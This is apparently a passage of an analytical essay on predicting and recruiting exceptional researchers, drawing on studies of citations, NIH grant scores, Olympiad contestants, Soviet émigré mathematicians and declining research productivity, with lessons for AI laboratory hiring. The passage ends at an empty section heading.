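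Researchers disagree about whether a scientist's record can predict anything beyond the influence of their old papers. Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, used ten citation measures and found it easy to predict future citations of papers a scientist had already published, but hardly possible to predict citations of papers they had yet to write. Penner and colleagues found a low but real correlation between a scientist's work in one five-year period and the next. They suggest that the difference in results may come from their sample of established scientists, which left out people who did weak work and quit. Sinatra's Q could not be estimated without such a correlation, so scientists probably do differ in some lasting way, at least among those who stay in research.

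Other studies of early careers don't settle whether exceptional researchers can be identified early. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* used a few facts about the start of a career to predict which quarter of the h-index or citation ranking a researcher would be in after 10, 15 or 20 years. The title overstates what the design can show, because the later rankings count the early papers and the sample includes only people who became prominent. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* followed staff at the University of Nevada, Reno. Those who later succeeded had started with an average h-index of 12.0, compared with 10.7 for those who didn't, a difference within the margin of error.

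In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) report that among people at the highest levels of science, music, sport and chess, those who performed better early reached lower peaks later. Earlier research had found that early success predicts later success, but they argue that it mostly studied young people and performers below the top level.

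Critics reply that this could be an artefact of studying only the very best. If people enter a sample because their early and late achievements together are outstanding, those who started slowly must have done extremely well later, so early and late success will appear negatively related even if early success helps. A second mistake is to dismiss prodigies because most adult stars weren't prodigies. If 10 of 100 prodigies and 90 of 9,900 other children become stars, 90% of stars were not prodigies, but prodigies are still 11 times as likely as other children to become stars.

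### What expert reviewers can see

Experts who read a research plan have information that citation counts lack. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. In an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications, after controlling for the applicant's previous record.

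*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants whose scores were in the best 20 percentiles. Better scores still went with more publications and citations, but they accounted for less than 1% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.09. Both analyses can be right. A 15% difference between averages is useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it does little to predict how any one project will turn out, because projects differ so much for other reasons.

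The correlation is also low partly because it was measured only among good applications. A test that separates strong candidates from weak ones will seem less accurate among the strong ones, who all have similar scores. If scores and results follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth implies one of roughly 0.2 across all applications. If the laboratory in the screening example used a test that accurate, its 1,000 hires would include 22 of the 100 exceptional people, which is better than chance but worse than any other method in this comparison. A leading AI laboratory has the same difficulty as the NIH, since most of the people it seriously considers are already good.

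Laboratories also have other early signals, such as mathematical olympiad results and experts' opinions of a candidate's research proposals. The screening table can be used for these signals too, once someone has measured how well they predict success in AI research. Nearly all the evidence on researchers' careers comes from physics, biology and medicine.

### When stricter selection picks worse people

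Requiring a higher score makes up for a weak test if luck follows a bell curve. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse* that this can fail if luck has a very heavy tail.

In a simple example, half of all candidates have a skill of 1 and half have 0, and a candidate's record is their skill plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then 76% of the candidates with a record above 1 are skilled, as are 94% of those above 3. If luck instead follows the very heavy-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues use, 67% of the candidates above 1 are skilled but only 53% of those above 10. A record above 10 requires so much luck that one unit of skill hardly helps, so an employer who accepts only these candidates, the top few per cent, does little better than choosing at random.

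Denrell and colleagues simulated the same effect over time with 50 firms. In every period, the worst 10% left and new firms replaced them, half of them skilled. When each firm kept its initial luck, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back almost to half, because the firms that survived longest had started with enormous luck. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even though the luck had the same heavy tail, so repeated success is good evidence of skill only if each success depends on new luck.

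The model concerns firms, but cumulative advantage can make the effects of luck last in research too. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) name such self-reinforcing success as one mechanism that weakens the link between performance and ability.

How much this matters depends on how luck is distributed. In Sinatra's model, skill multiplies luck and both are lognormal, so a more successful paper always implies a better author on average. A paper with ten times the usual number of citations raises the best estimate of its author's Q by only about 50%. Five such papers raise it 3.4-fold, if their luck was independent. Under either model, an employer should therefore prefer several good results to one spectacular one.

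### Hiring when prediction is weak

These results favour trial periods. An AI laboratory can often judge an experiment within months, rather than waiting ten years for citations, so a newcomer who works on several projects can build a short record in a year. The projects should be as independent as possible, with different problems and different managers, because results under a single brilliant manager may reflect the manager's ability more than the newcomer's.

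Trials can make it worthwhile to hire people who would not be worth employing permanently. In the earlier example, 1,000 people hired at random lost the laboratory 110 units in a year. If a year's work reveals which ten are exceptional and the laboratory keeps only those, it gains 88 units in every later year and recovers its loss in fifteen months. If it keeps ten people but only five are exceptional, it gains 43 units a year and takes about two and a half years to recover the loss. The value of hiring one more researcher on trial comes mostly from the chance that the laboratory will keep them.

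These calculations leave out the time newcomers take from their colleagues and the chips they use. People with secure jobs elsewhere may also refuse a trial, and those who leave afterwards take what they have learned to competitors. A laboratory short of computing power may do better to run fewer, longer trials than to try out a thousand people who each get too few chips to show their ability.

Paying for a proven record makes most sense when mistakes are expensive. Someone who chooses which ten large experiments a laboratory runs can waste a great deal of computing power, so it is worth paying a lot for a candidate with a few independent successes. Those successes are worth less if the candidate achieved them with a team and equipment that will stay behind. When every competitor can see the same record, bidding also pushes the candidate's pay up towards their expected value, so the winning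 laboratory may gain little from choosing well. A laboratory can gain more when it knows something its competitors don't, for example because its own staff have worked with someone whose best results are not yet public.

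## Studies of talented people who never enter research

Trial periods and bidding wars involve people who already want the job. Others with as much ability may never apply, because they went to poor schools, could not afford to study abroad or chose a different career. Recruiting them could add more than hiring the next-best applicants. In the earlier example of a field that hires the best 1,000 people from a pool of 100,000, the next 1,000 average about 8 units each. The best 1,000 from an equally large and able pool that the field has ignored would average 20, the same as the current staff.

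People who never enter research have no research record to study, so economists start from a measure of talent in childhood or adolescence and follow everyone who did well on it.

### Olympiad mathematicians

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the 4,710 teenagers who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country can send up to six school students to this annual contest, where they attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants to records of doctorates, mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Most studies of scientific careers include only people who stayed in science, but this one also covers those who left mathematics after school.

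The average score was about 16 out of 42. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists with a doctorate were fifty times as likely as doctoral graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal. A high score may itself help a career by raising someone's confidence or getting them into a better university, an effect that Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test directly.

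Contestants from poorer countries scored at least as well on average as those from rich ones, but fewer of them became mathematicians. Of the contestants from high-income countries, 26% earned a mathematics doctorate. Among contestants with the same score, the share was 15 percentage points lower for those from low-income countries, 10 points lower for lower-middle-income and 4 points lower for upper-middle-income countries.

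Agarwal and Gaule also report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than rich-country contestants with the same score. The evidence that there is a gap is much stronger than the evidence for these exact percentages. Many contestants published nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the regressions use the logarithm of one plus the number of publications or citations. The coefficients, −0.337 and −0.560, correspond to falls of 29% and 43% in that sum, and the fall in the number itself could be quite different.

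Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if Olympiad contestants from all countries produced as much as equally scoring contestants from rich countries, the group's publications would rise by 10% and its citations by 17%. The gain is modest partly because about half of the contestants already came from rich countries. The estimate covers only the contestants' output, which is a small part of mathematics. They could not estimate what it would cost to achieve this gain.

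How much of this gain can be achieved depends on why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and people with little money may prefer better-paid work to an academic career. Scholarships could help with both problems. But contestants from poorer countries may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. Or they may have entered mainly to win a university place and never wanted to be mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule cannot tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

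### Childhood test scores and family income

Teenagers who reach the Olympiad have already overcome many obstacles. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied the whole population of American children, in research known as "Lost Einsteins", and linked the chance of becoming an inventor, meaning someone who holds a patent, to parents' income. Among children from the richest 1% of families, 8.3 in every 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.84 in every 1,000 from families below the median income (Brookings, 2017). Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as children born in Alabama, according to Agarwal and Gaule's summary of the research.

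Children from rich families might have more ability, or children from poorer families might prefer safer careers, so a tenfold gap doesn't show that nine out of ten potential inventors from poorer families are missing. Bell and colleagues tried to separate ability from the other explanations using third-grade mathematics scores, from when children are about eight. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but only if their families were well off. According to Opportunity Insights, a research group that Chetty directs, low-income children with scores in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores.

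This is strong evidence that many able eight-year-olds never become inventors, but weaker evidence that a laboratory could find them as adults. Low-income children fall further behind at school every year, and by eighth grade, at about age thirteen, differences in test scores account for half of the gap in invention. Even if an employer removed every barrier to hiring 22-year-olds, it would be too late for many who had fallen behind.

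At the universities whose students patent most, such as MIT, students from poor and rich families later patent at fairly similar rates. Opportunity Insights takes this as evidence that most of the gap in patenting between rich and poor arises before people start work. However, these universities are very selective, so the poor students they admit may be unusually able or determined, and these students' patenting doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done.

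Mother Jones questions whether "lost Einsteins" describes all the excluded groups equally well. Most inventors scored above the 90th percentile in mathematics and reading as children. Many girls also score well but never become inventors, so the phrase suits them. The magazine considers the case less clear for poor children and children of colour. This objection is strongest against programmes that only encourage people who already score well, and weaker against better early schooling, which could raise the number of high scorers.

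Getting a patent is also much easier than having an exceptional research career. At the rate for children from the richest families, 830 out of 100,000 would become inventors, and most of them would not be stars of any kind.

### Mathematicians who move abroad

Some talented people do enter research but work where they achieve less than they could elsewhere. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied the 2,272 Olympiad medallists from 1981 to 2000. They compared those who lived abroad in 2016 with those who had stayed in their home country, controlling for score, year and country of origin.

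Medallists who moved to the United States produced 5.2 times as many citation-weighted publications as those who stayed at home. Those who moved to countries other than the United States and Britain produced 3.2 times as many, so migrants to the United States produced about 1.6 times as many as these other migrants. According to the paper's abstract, migrants to the United States are "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries". In the results, however, the sixfold figure compares them with medallists who stayed at home, and it is for invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

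In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 contestants, mostly recent ones, from 76 countries. Of those from developing countries, 66% most wanted to study in the United States, but only 25% did. The main obstacle was money. In this group, 57% named tuition or living costs as a very important reason for not applying to American universities, while at most 15% named the immigration climate. Respondents also made hypothetical choices, such as between an unfunded place at Stanford and a funded place at New York University. Those from developing countries chose the funded place 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the whole sample. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scholarships would probably attract more talent than a promise of permanent residence after graduation.

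They estimate that if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so, each future cohort's scientific output would rise by 42%. The calculation mistakenly treats migrants to the United States as 4.2 times as productive as stayers, when the regression implies that they are 4.2 times *more* productive, or 5.2 times as productive. Correcting this and the equivalent figure for other migrants gives 44%. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, puts the gain at up to 50%.

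All these estimates assume that moving caused the whole difference in productivity. But even among people with the same Olympiad score, more ambitious mathematicians may be more likely to move. If half of the difference (on a logarithmic scale) came from advantages the movers already had, the gain would fall from 44% to 19%.

Agarwal and colleagues' method of tracing people may exaggerate the difference further. They found current jobs and locations for only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest lived in their home countries. Active mathematicians are easy to find online, so many of the untraced people had probably stopped publishing, wherever they lived. Counting them all as stayers would lower the stayers' average.

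According to the 2023 version, the difference arises mostly because academics in the United States are more productive, and less because of differences in who enters academia. Much of the estimated gain would therefore come from people who would have been researchers anyway. They would produce more, but the number of researchers worldwide would not rise, so a model that counted only researchers would miss this part of the gain.

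### How many people are missing above a threshold

The Olympiad data can be used to estimate how many more researchers of a given ability there would be if people from poorer countries entered research at the same rate as others. Entering research here means earning a mathematics doctorate. The table shows the results of applying Agarwal and Gaule's regression to 1,000 contestants with an average score and 1,000 with a very high one.

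| Olympiad score | Doctorates at present | Doctorates if all entered at the rich-country rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 218 | 265 | 22% |
| 35 | 427 | 474 | 11% |

The number of extra doctorates is the same in both rows because the regression assumes the same percentage-point gap at every score, and the calculation assumes the same mix of countries at both scores. The proportional gain is half as large at the higher score because more of the best contestants already become mathematicians. A field that needs a few people of the highest ability would therefore gain proportionally less from removing this barrier than a field that can use anyone of Olympiad standard.

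These figures leave out everyone who never reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have only about 15% of the world's population, but Agarwal and Gaule report that these countries produce 48% of contestants and 64% of gold medallists. If people elsewhere reached each standard at the same rate as people in high-income countries, there would be 3.2 times as many people of contestant standard and 4.3 times as many of gold-medal standard. Here the gain is larger at the higher threshold, and both gains are far larger than those in the table.

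The difference between 3.2 and 4.3 deserves little weight. Luxembourg can send as many contestants as India, so reaching the contest takes much more ability in some countries than in others. Contestants from rich countries also didn't score higher on average, which is hard to reconcile with their large share of gold medals. The more reliable conclusion is that many more talented people are missing before the Olympiad than after it.

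Whether employers could hire those people depends on how poor schooling has affected them. Suppose two equally large groups are born with the same talent, but worse schools lower the second group's average ability by half a standard deviation by adulthood. Ability follows a bell curve in both groups, and until now only the first has entered research. If the second group enters at the same rate, there will be 24% more researchers above the level that one in 100 of the first group reaches, and 9% more above the level that one in 100,000 reaches. If the second group had equally good schools as well, the number would double at both levels. Opening jobs to adults would thus recover only a small part of the exceptional talent that better schooling could have produced.

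### From mathematics to AI

Olympiad contestants have some of the skills that AI laboratories want, but they may face different barriers in AI than in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that some talented people from poorer countries leave mathematics for better-paid work. AI research is very well paid, so it may attract some of these people. But moving abroad could be a larger obstacle than in mathematics, because the companies with the most computing power are in a few countries. The 22% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many people are missing from AI, and it could be too high or too low.

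Drawing people into AI may also slow progress in other fields. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from low-income countries made up for their absence from mathematics by working in other academic fields. But medallists from upper-middle-income countries were 8 percentage points more likely than those from rich countries to be academics outside mathematics, so some of those missing from mathematics are doing other research. Similarly, a physicist who joins an AI laboratory adds to progress in AI but takes something away from physics. A government deciding whether to pay for such a move should subtract the loss to physics from the gain to AI, although the loss can be left out of a forecast of AI progress.

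The benefits of widening the pool also take a long time to arrive. Of the contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, 90% did so within 13 years of their last Olympiad. A scholarship programme that began with 18-year-olds in 2026 might therefore take until 2039 to produce nearly all of its doctorates, and one for eight-year-olds would take about ten years longer. Laboratories can shorten the wait by hiring people before they have a doctorate. The fastest option is to recruit trained researchers who cannot yet move to where the jobs are, but this does not help people who left education early.

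## Natural experiments in which researcher numbers changed suddenly

Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States may have been more ambitious than those who stayed, so it is hard to tell how much the move itself helped them. Studies of headcount have a similar problem, because universities and companies tend to hire where research is already going well. A field that adds 500 people and then makes a breakthrough might have made it without them.

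Economists look for natural experiments, which are events, such as the collapse of a state, that change the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to how promising their work is. Suppose mathematicians in fields that suddenly receive many newcomers go from ten papers each to eight, while those in fields that receive hardly any go from ten to eleven. The estimated effect is a loss of three papers each, because the first group would presumably also have gained one if nobody had arrived. This method, called difference-in-differences, can't detect an effect that both groups share. The estimate is also wrong if the newcomers help or harm the comparison group, for example because a university moves money from one field to the other.

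### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For decades, the Soviet government kept its mathematicians away from Western colleagues. It opened their letters, restricted their travel and required special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its 12,000 active mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

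*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not. It followed 29,392 mathematicians from 1978 to 2008. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

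Americans whose fields overlapped more with the Soviet mix published less after 1992. The regression implies that someone whose mix of fields correlated perfectly with the Soviet mix lost 2.2 papers over 17 years, relative to someone with a correlation of zero. Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of around a third for the average American, but few Americans had close to complete overlap. Among those who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3%.

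The losses were much larger for some groups. Among the quarter of American mathematicians with the most overlap, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by about 18%. Complete overlap tripled the yearly chance that a mathematician with less than ten years' experience would stop publishing, but had no clear effect on more experienced mathematicians. Many of those who changed jobs went to weaker departments.

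Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the Americans would have published without the influx, to find out whether American mathematics as a whole gained. For 1992–1999, they extended each person's earlier publication pattern. For 1992–2008, they used the main regression and removed the effect of overlap. The table gives papers per year, rounded.

| | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for Americans without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
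| Americans' actual output | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés' output in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Change in the total | −236 | +284 |

Neither change in the total is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that there is no evidence that the émigrés greatly enlarged American mathematics. That conclusion is fair, but the long-run estimate is too imprecise to show that the émigrés added nothing. Its 95% range runs from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610, so it is compatible with complete displacement and also with all 433 of the émigrés' papers being additional. The short-run range ends at a gain of about 135, well below the 371 papers the émigrés published, which suggests displacement.

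The two estimates also imply very different amounts of displacement per newcomer. In the long-run estimate, Americans lost about 0.4 papers a year for each émigré, roughly what one or two average American mathematicians published. That loss is what we would expect if each arrival took about one job. In the short-run estimate, they lost 1.8 papers a year, the output of about five average Americans. Competition for jobs can hardly explain a loss that large. Competition for journal space may explain some of it, and the predictions may also have been poor. In the 1990s, the quarter of Americans with the least overlap published 39% more than predicted, which suggests that earlier publication patterns did not reliably predict output in that decade.

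Jobs were scarce. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the best departments it fell. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. Young Americans without tenure were the easiest to displace.

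Because journal space is limited, the number of papers is also an imperfect measure of how much mathematics people did. Citations are a partial check. Total citations were about 4% higher than predicted, a difference also well within the margin of error. Borjas and Doran add that a theorem stays true forever, so a dull proof that nobody wrote might have led to an important one decades later.

Their totals also count each paper in full for every co-author, so more collaboration would raise the totals even if the number of separate papers stayed the same.

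Americans who worked on topics similar to those of Soviet mathematicians might have published less after the Cold War anyway, perhaps because their fields went out of fashion. Borjas and Doran accounted for changes over time within each field, and the result was almost the same. They also found that, among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés settled and where mathematicians competed more in international journals. But ten countries are very few for a regression with two explanatory variables, and the link with émigré numbers was much weaker across all 26 countries in the data.

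### Larger teams where Soviet ideas arrived

The collapse of the Soviet Union brought Soviet ideas as well as mathematicians to the United States. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, so it is hard to know whether American mathematicians were reacting to new competitors or to new theorems.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) focused on the Soviets' ideas in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* They tested the "burden of knowledge", Benjamin Jones's theory that as a field accumulates results, each person can master a smaller part of it and has to work with others who know the rest. If the theory is right, teams should have grown most in the fields where the Soviets were furthest ahead.

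Agrawal and colleagues compared the three most Soviet-dominated subfields of theoretical mathematics with the three least, leaving out all papers with a Soviet author. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in 1970–1990 to 1.78 in the following twenty years in the Soviet-dominated subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others. After adjusting for general trends, they put the extra growth at 8%. Authors in the Soviet-dominated subfields also became more specialised, as the number of narrow topics they published on fell by 7% relative to authors elsewhere.

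Fiercer competition could also produce larger teams, if people shared work to publish more. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals in Japan, where hardly any Soviet mathematicians settled, and found the same pattern. In the later journal version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) report that the growth of teams in other countries did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived there. This evidence favours the burden-of-knowledge explanation, though Japanese mathematicians also compete for space in international journals. The result also loses statistical significance when all 33 subfields are ranked by Soviet dominance on a continuous scale.

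Larger teams change the value of one more researcher. If mathematicians each put their names to as many papers as before, going from 1.34 to 1.78 authors per paper reduces the number of separate papers by a quarter. But if a problem needs two specialities, someone who could not have written the paper alone may be essential to it.

### Losing competitors, colleagues and co-authors

*Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) studied the 11,173 mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Some had lost people who worked on the same topics, some had lost colleagues in their own department, and some had lost co-authors, and these losses had quite different effects.

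- When 10 percentage points more of the people working on the same topics left, those who stayed published about 7% more.
- The departure of colleagues from the same department had no consistent effect.
- The departure of co-authors made no difference on average. But among the 5% of mathematicians with the best co-authors, losing a tenth of them reduced output by about 8%.

Mathematicians did not emigrate at random, and a well-connected group of co-authors might have had both more emigrants and better prospects at home. Borjas and Doran therefore used the fact that Jewish mathematicians were about twice as likely to leave as others, because of Soviet antisemitism and Israel's offer of citizenship. They estimated how output changed for people who, judging by surnames, had many Jewish competitors, colleagues or co-authors before the collapse. This method works only if having had Jewish colleagues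 affected later output solely through emigration. If the end of official antisemitism improved the prospects of Jewish mathematicians who stayed, it could have affected their co-authors too.

The gain from losing competitors also appeared when Borjas and Doran counted only papers in leading journals, so it probably wasn't just a result of the space that emigrants left in Russian-language journals. They suggest that the departures freed research posts, for which Soviet scientists had often waited years.

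Mathematicians whose excellent co-authors emigrated lost those joint papers and also published less work that involved no émigré. They may have taken longer to discard bad ideas because they could no longer try out half-formed ones on a brilliant friend. A column on VoxEU argues that policy should therefore focus on collaboration, which could increase total output instead of leaving researchers to compete for scarce resources. This may be difficult, because these mathematicians had chosen one another, and pairs put together by a manager might gain much less.

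### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law it used to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments in several studies.

*Quality Matters* (2010) followed doctoral students in mathematics. Students whose departments lost eminent professors did worse than students elsewhere. It estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

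Established scientists seem to have depended much less on the people around them. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts published about as much after their colleagues were dismissed as before, even when those colleagues had been outstanding. Borjas and Doran point out that such a result is the net effect of losing good advice and facing less competition for money and promotion. Unchanged output could mean that neither mattered or that they cancelled out.

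The departments themselves did not recover for decades. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect soon disappeared. Dismissing stars did the most harm. This is consistent with the finding about colleagues, because a department loses what the dismissed scientists would have written even if everyone else works as well as before. Its output may also stay low if able young people no longer want to join it.

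The dismissals of scientists from German universities in the 1930s are limited evidence about research today. Scientists then worked in smaller teams, so they lost less when a colleague left. Political interference and war also disrupted the universities, and comparing departments removes those effects only if they were equal across departments.

Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger compared American inventors' patents in the émigré chemists' fields with their patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields, mostly because new inventors entered those fields. Inventors who were already there did not become more productive.

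The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow. To account for this, Moser and colleagues also looked at the fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they came to the United States, and still found a substantial increase in patenting. It is harder to rule out that the new inventors would otherwise have patented something else, in which case chemistry as a whole gained less than 31%.

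### Who adds, who displaces and who helps

Strong newcomers seem to have drawn more people into American chemistry but pushed people out of American mathematics. A plausible reason is that companies could hire more chemists when there was more to invent, while mathematics departments had almost the same number of posts as before. The comparison is only suggestive, since the subjects, periods and measures all differ.

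When the number of research posts is fixed, the value of a newcomer depends on whom they replace. The émigré mathematicians published about four times as much as the average American mathematician, so mathematics could gain even if each of them took someone's job. An ordinary newcomer who replaces another ordinary researcher adds almost nothing.

The studies agree more about who benefits from exceptional people. Students and close collaborators do, while colleagues who merely work nearby seem to gain little. In American mathematics, students of Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. A study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which both of Borjas and Doran's papers cite, found that biologists who had written papers with a star became less productive after the star's unexpected death. The émigrés' American co-authors avoided the fall in highly cited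 papers that others in their fields experienced, but they did not write more of them than before. If help from a star requires direct contact, the star's time limits how many people can benefit.

Hardly anyone has tested whether ordinary researchers raise the output of exceptional ones. In all these episodes, economists mainly measured the effects of unusually strong people arriving or leaving. The closest evidence comes from Soviet mathematicians, whose output showed no clear change when they lost less distinguished co-authors. But most of the mathematicians left behind were not stars either, and the estimate is so imprecise that losing all their ordinary co-authors could have reduced their output by nearly half or raised it by nearly half.

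A proper test of the Ortega hypothesis would need an event that took ordinary staff, including programmers and technicians, away from some excellent scientists but not others. A visa lottery might do this if it randomly refused entry to assistants whom laboratories had already chosen. Mathematics is a poor field for such a test because mathematicians need few assistants and have no equipment to maintain.

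### From university posts to AI laboratories

An AI laboratory that grows fivefold in two years is not short of posts, so a new researcher need not take anyone's job. Experiment compute is more likely to be scarce, so a new researcher's large experiment may displace someone else's. As with fixed university posts, the laboratory gains only if the new experiment is better than the one it displaces, and an ordinary recruit's experiment may not be.

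A laboratory can still adjust more easily than a mathematics department. Its managers can give computing time to a different person next month, while a university can't give a tenured professor's post to a better applicant. The laboratory can also buy more chips, whereas Harvard couldn't find funding for its newcomers. And newcomers who make other people's experiments cheaper or more reliable leave more computing time for everyone. For these reasons, AI laboratories probably suffer less displacement than American mathematics did in the 1990s, especially when they buy chips as fast as they hire.

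Even with more chips, senior researchers' limited time can still hold back progress. Borjas and Doran suggest that new research enters a field's common knowledge only if the field's leading people find time to absorb it. If 1,000 researchers each propose one experiment a month and ten senior colleagues divide the proposals among themselves, each has 100 to read. If the number of researchers doubles and there are still ten senior colleagues, each has 200, and good ideas from unknown newcomers may be the easiest to overlook.

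## Long-run data on research growth and average ability

If newcomers take jobs, chips or senior colleagues' attention from other researchers, output should grow more slowly than headcount over the decades, as it has in the United States. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep that pace. Across the whole economy, the number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s while growth in the economy's productivity slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

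These figures describe the average researcher, and the marginal one may have been worth more or less. If ideas were getting harder to find, growth might have collapsed without the extra researchers. But if each generation of recruits was weaker than the last, the extra researchers may have added little, and part of the fall in productivity came from their lower ability rather than from research getting harder.

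### Counting researchers by what they cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for differences in ability by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, rather than counting researchers. If such men earn $100,000 on average, a company that spends $10 million on research has 100 "effective researchers", whether it employs 100 people at that wage or 50 at twice the wage. The OECD notes that readers new to growth economics often overlook this measure and wrongly think the argument is that a fixed number of researchers should produce steady exponential growth.

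The adjustment works if researchers become weaker than other graduates and their pay falls accordingly, because the same headcount then costs less and is counted as fewer researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) point out in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that it fails if the ability of all graduates falls together. Suppose that a field employs 100 people in 1960, each with 2 units of ability, and that employers pay $50,000 per unit. In 2017 it employs 600 people with 1 unit each, at $100,000 per unit. The average salary is $100,000 in both years, so dividing spending by salary shows the number of researchers rising sixfold, from 100 to 600. But total ability has only tripled, from 200 units to 600, so research productivity has fallen by less than the adjusted count suggests.

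The correct divisor would be the price of one unit of ability, but calculating that from average wages requires knowing average ability. In a supplement dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare Bloom and colleagues' adjusted series with their own count of American researchers since 1960 and find that the two grew similarly.

### Who becomes a researcher

Ekerdt and Wu estimate the change in ability with a Roy model, which takes its name from a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy. In this model, people differ in how good they are at each occupation and choose the one that offers them most. Someone who could earn $95,000 in research and $100,000 in law becomes a lawyer. If research pay rises by 10%, this person switches to research and probably lowers the average ability of researchers. Someone who could earn $190,000 in research and $200,000 in law also switches, but probably raises the average.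 Whether average ability falls as a field grows therefore depends on which kind of person is more common among those close to switching.

In Ekerdt and Wu's version, people first choose whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers or take other graduate jobs. They differ in three abilities: one useful in every graduate job, one specific to research and one specific to other graduate work. All three follow lognormal distributions that don't change over time.

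The data come from a national survey of American graduates, which asks what they mainly do at work. Ekerdt and Wu count graduates as researchers if they work in a scientific, engineering or related occupation and mainly do research or development. They apply each occupation's share of researchers to census data going back to 1960. The group figures in the supplement imply that researchers rose from about 0.8% of workers in 1960 to 2.2% in 2021. Graduates rose faster, from 10% to 39% of workers, so the share of graduates who do research fell from 8% to under 6%.

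Ekerdt and Wu estimate the ability of people on the border between research and other jobs using graduates whom the survey interviewed more than once between 2010 and 2015. They assume that people who move into or out of research are close to the border. After adjustment for gender, race and Hispanic origin, those about to leave research earned 5.2% less on average than researchers who stayed. Those about to enter research earned 13.4% more than graduates who stayed in other jobs. A second survey, which identifies scientists and engineers but not researchers, shows the same pattern.

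On this evidence, the marginal researcher is slightly less able than the average researcher and more able than the average graduate in another job. But pay before a move is an imperfect measure of ability. A researcher may earn little and leave because their project is failing, even if they would have done well on a better one.

### How far average ability fell

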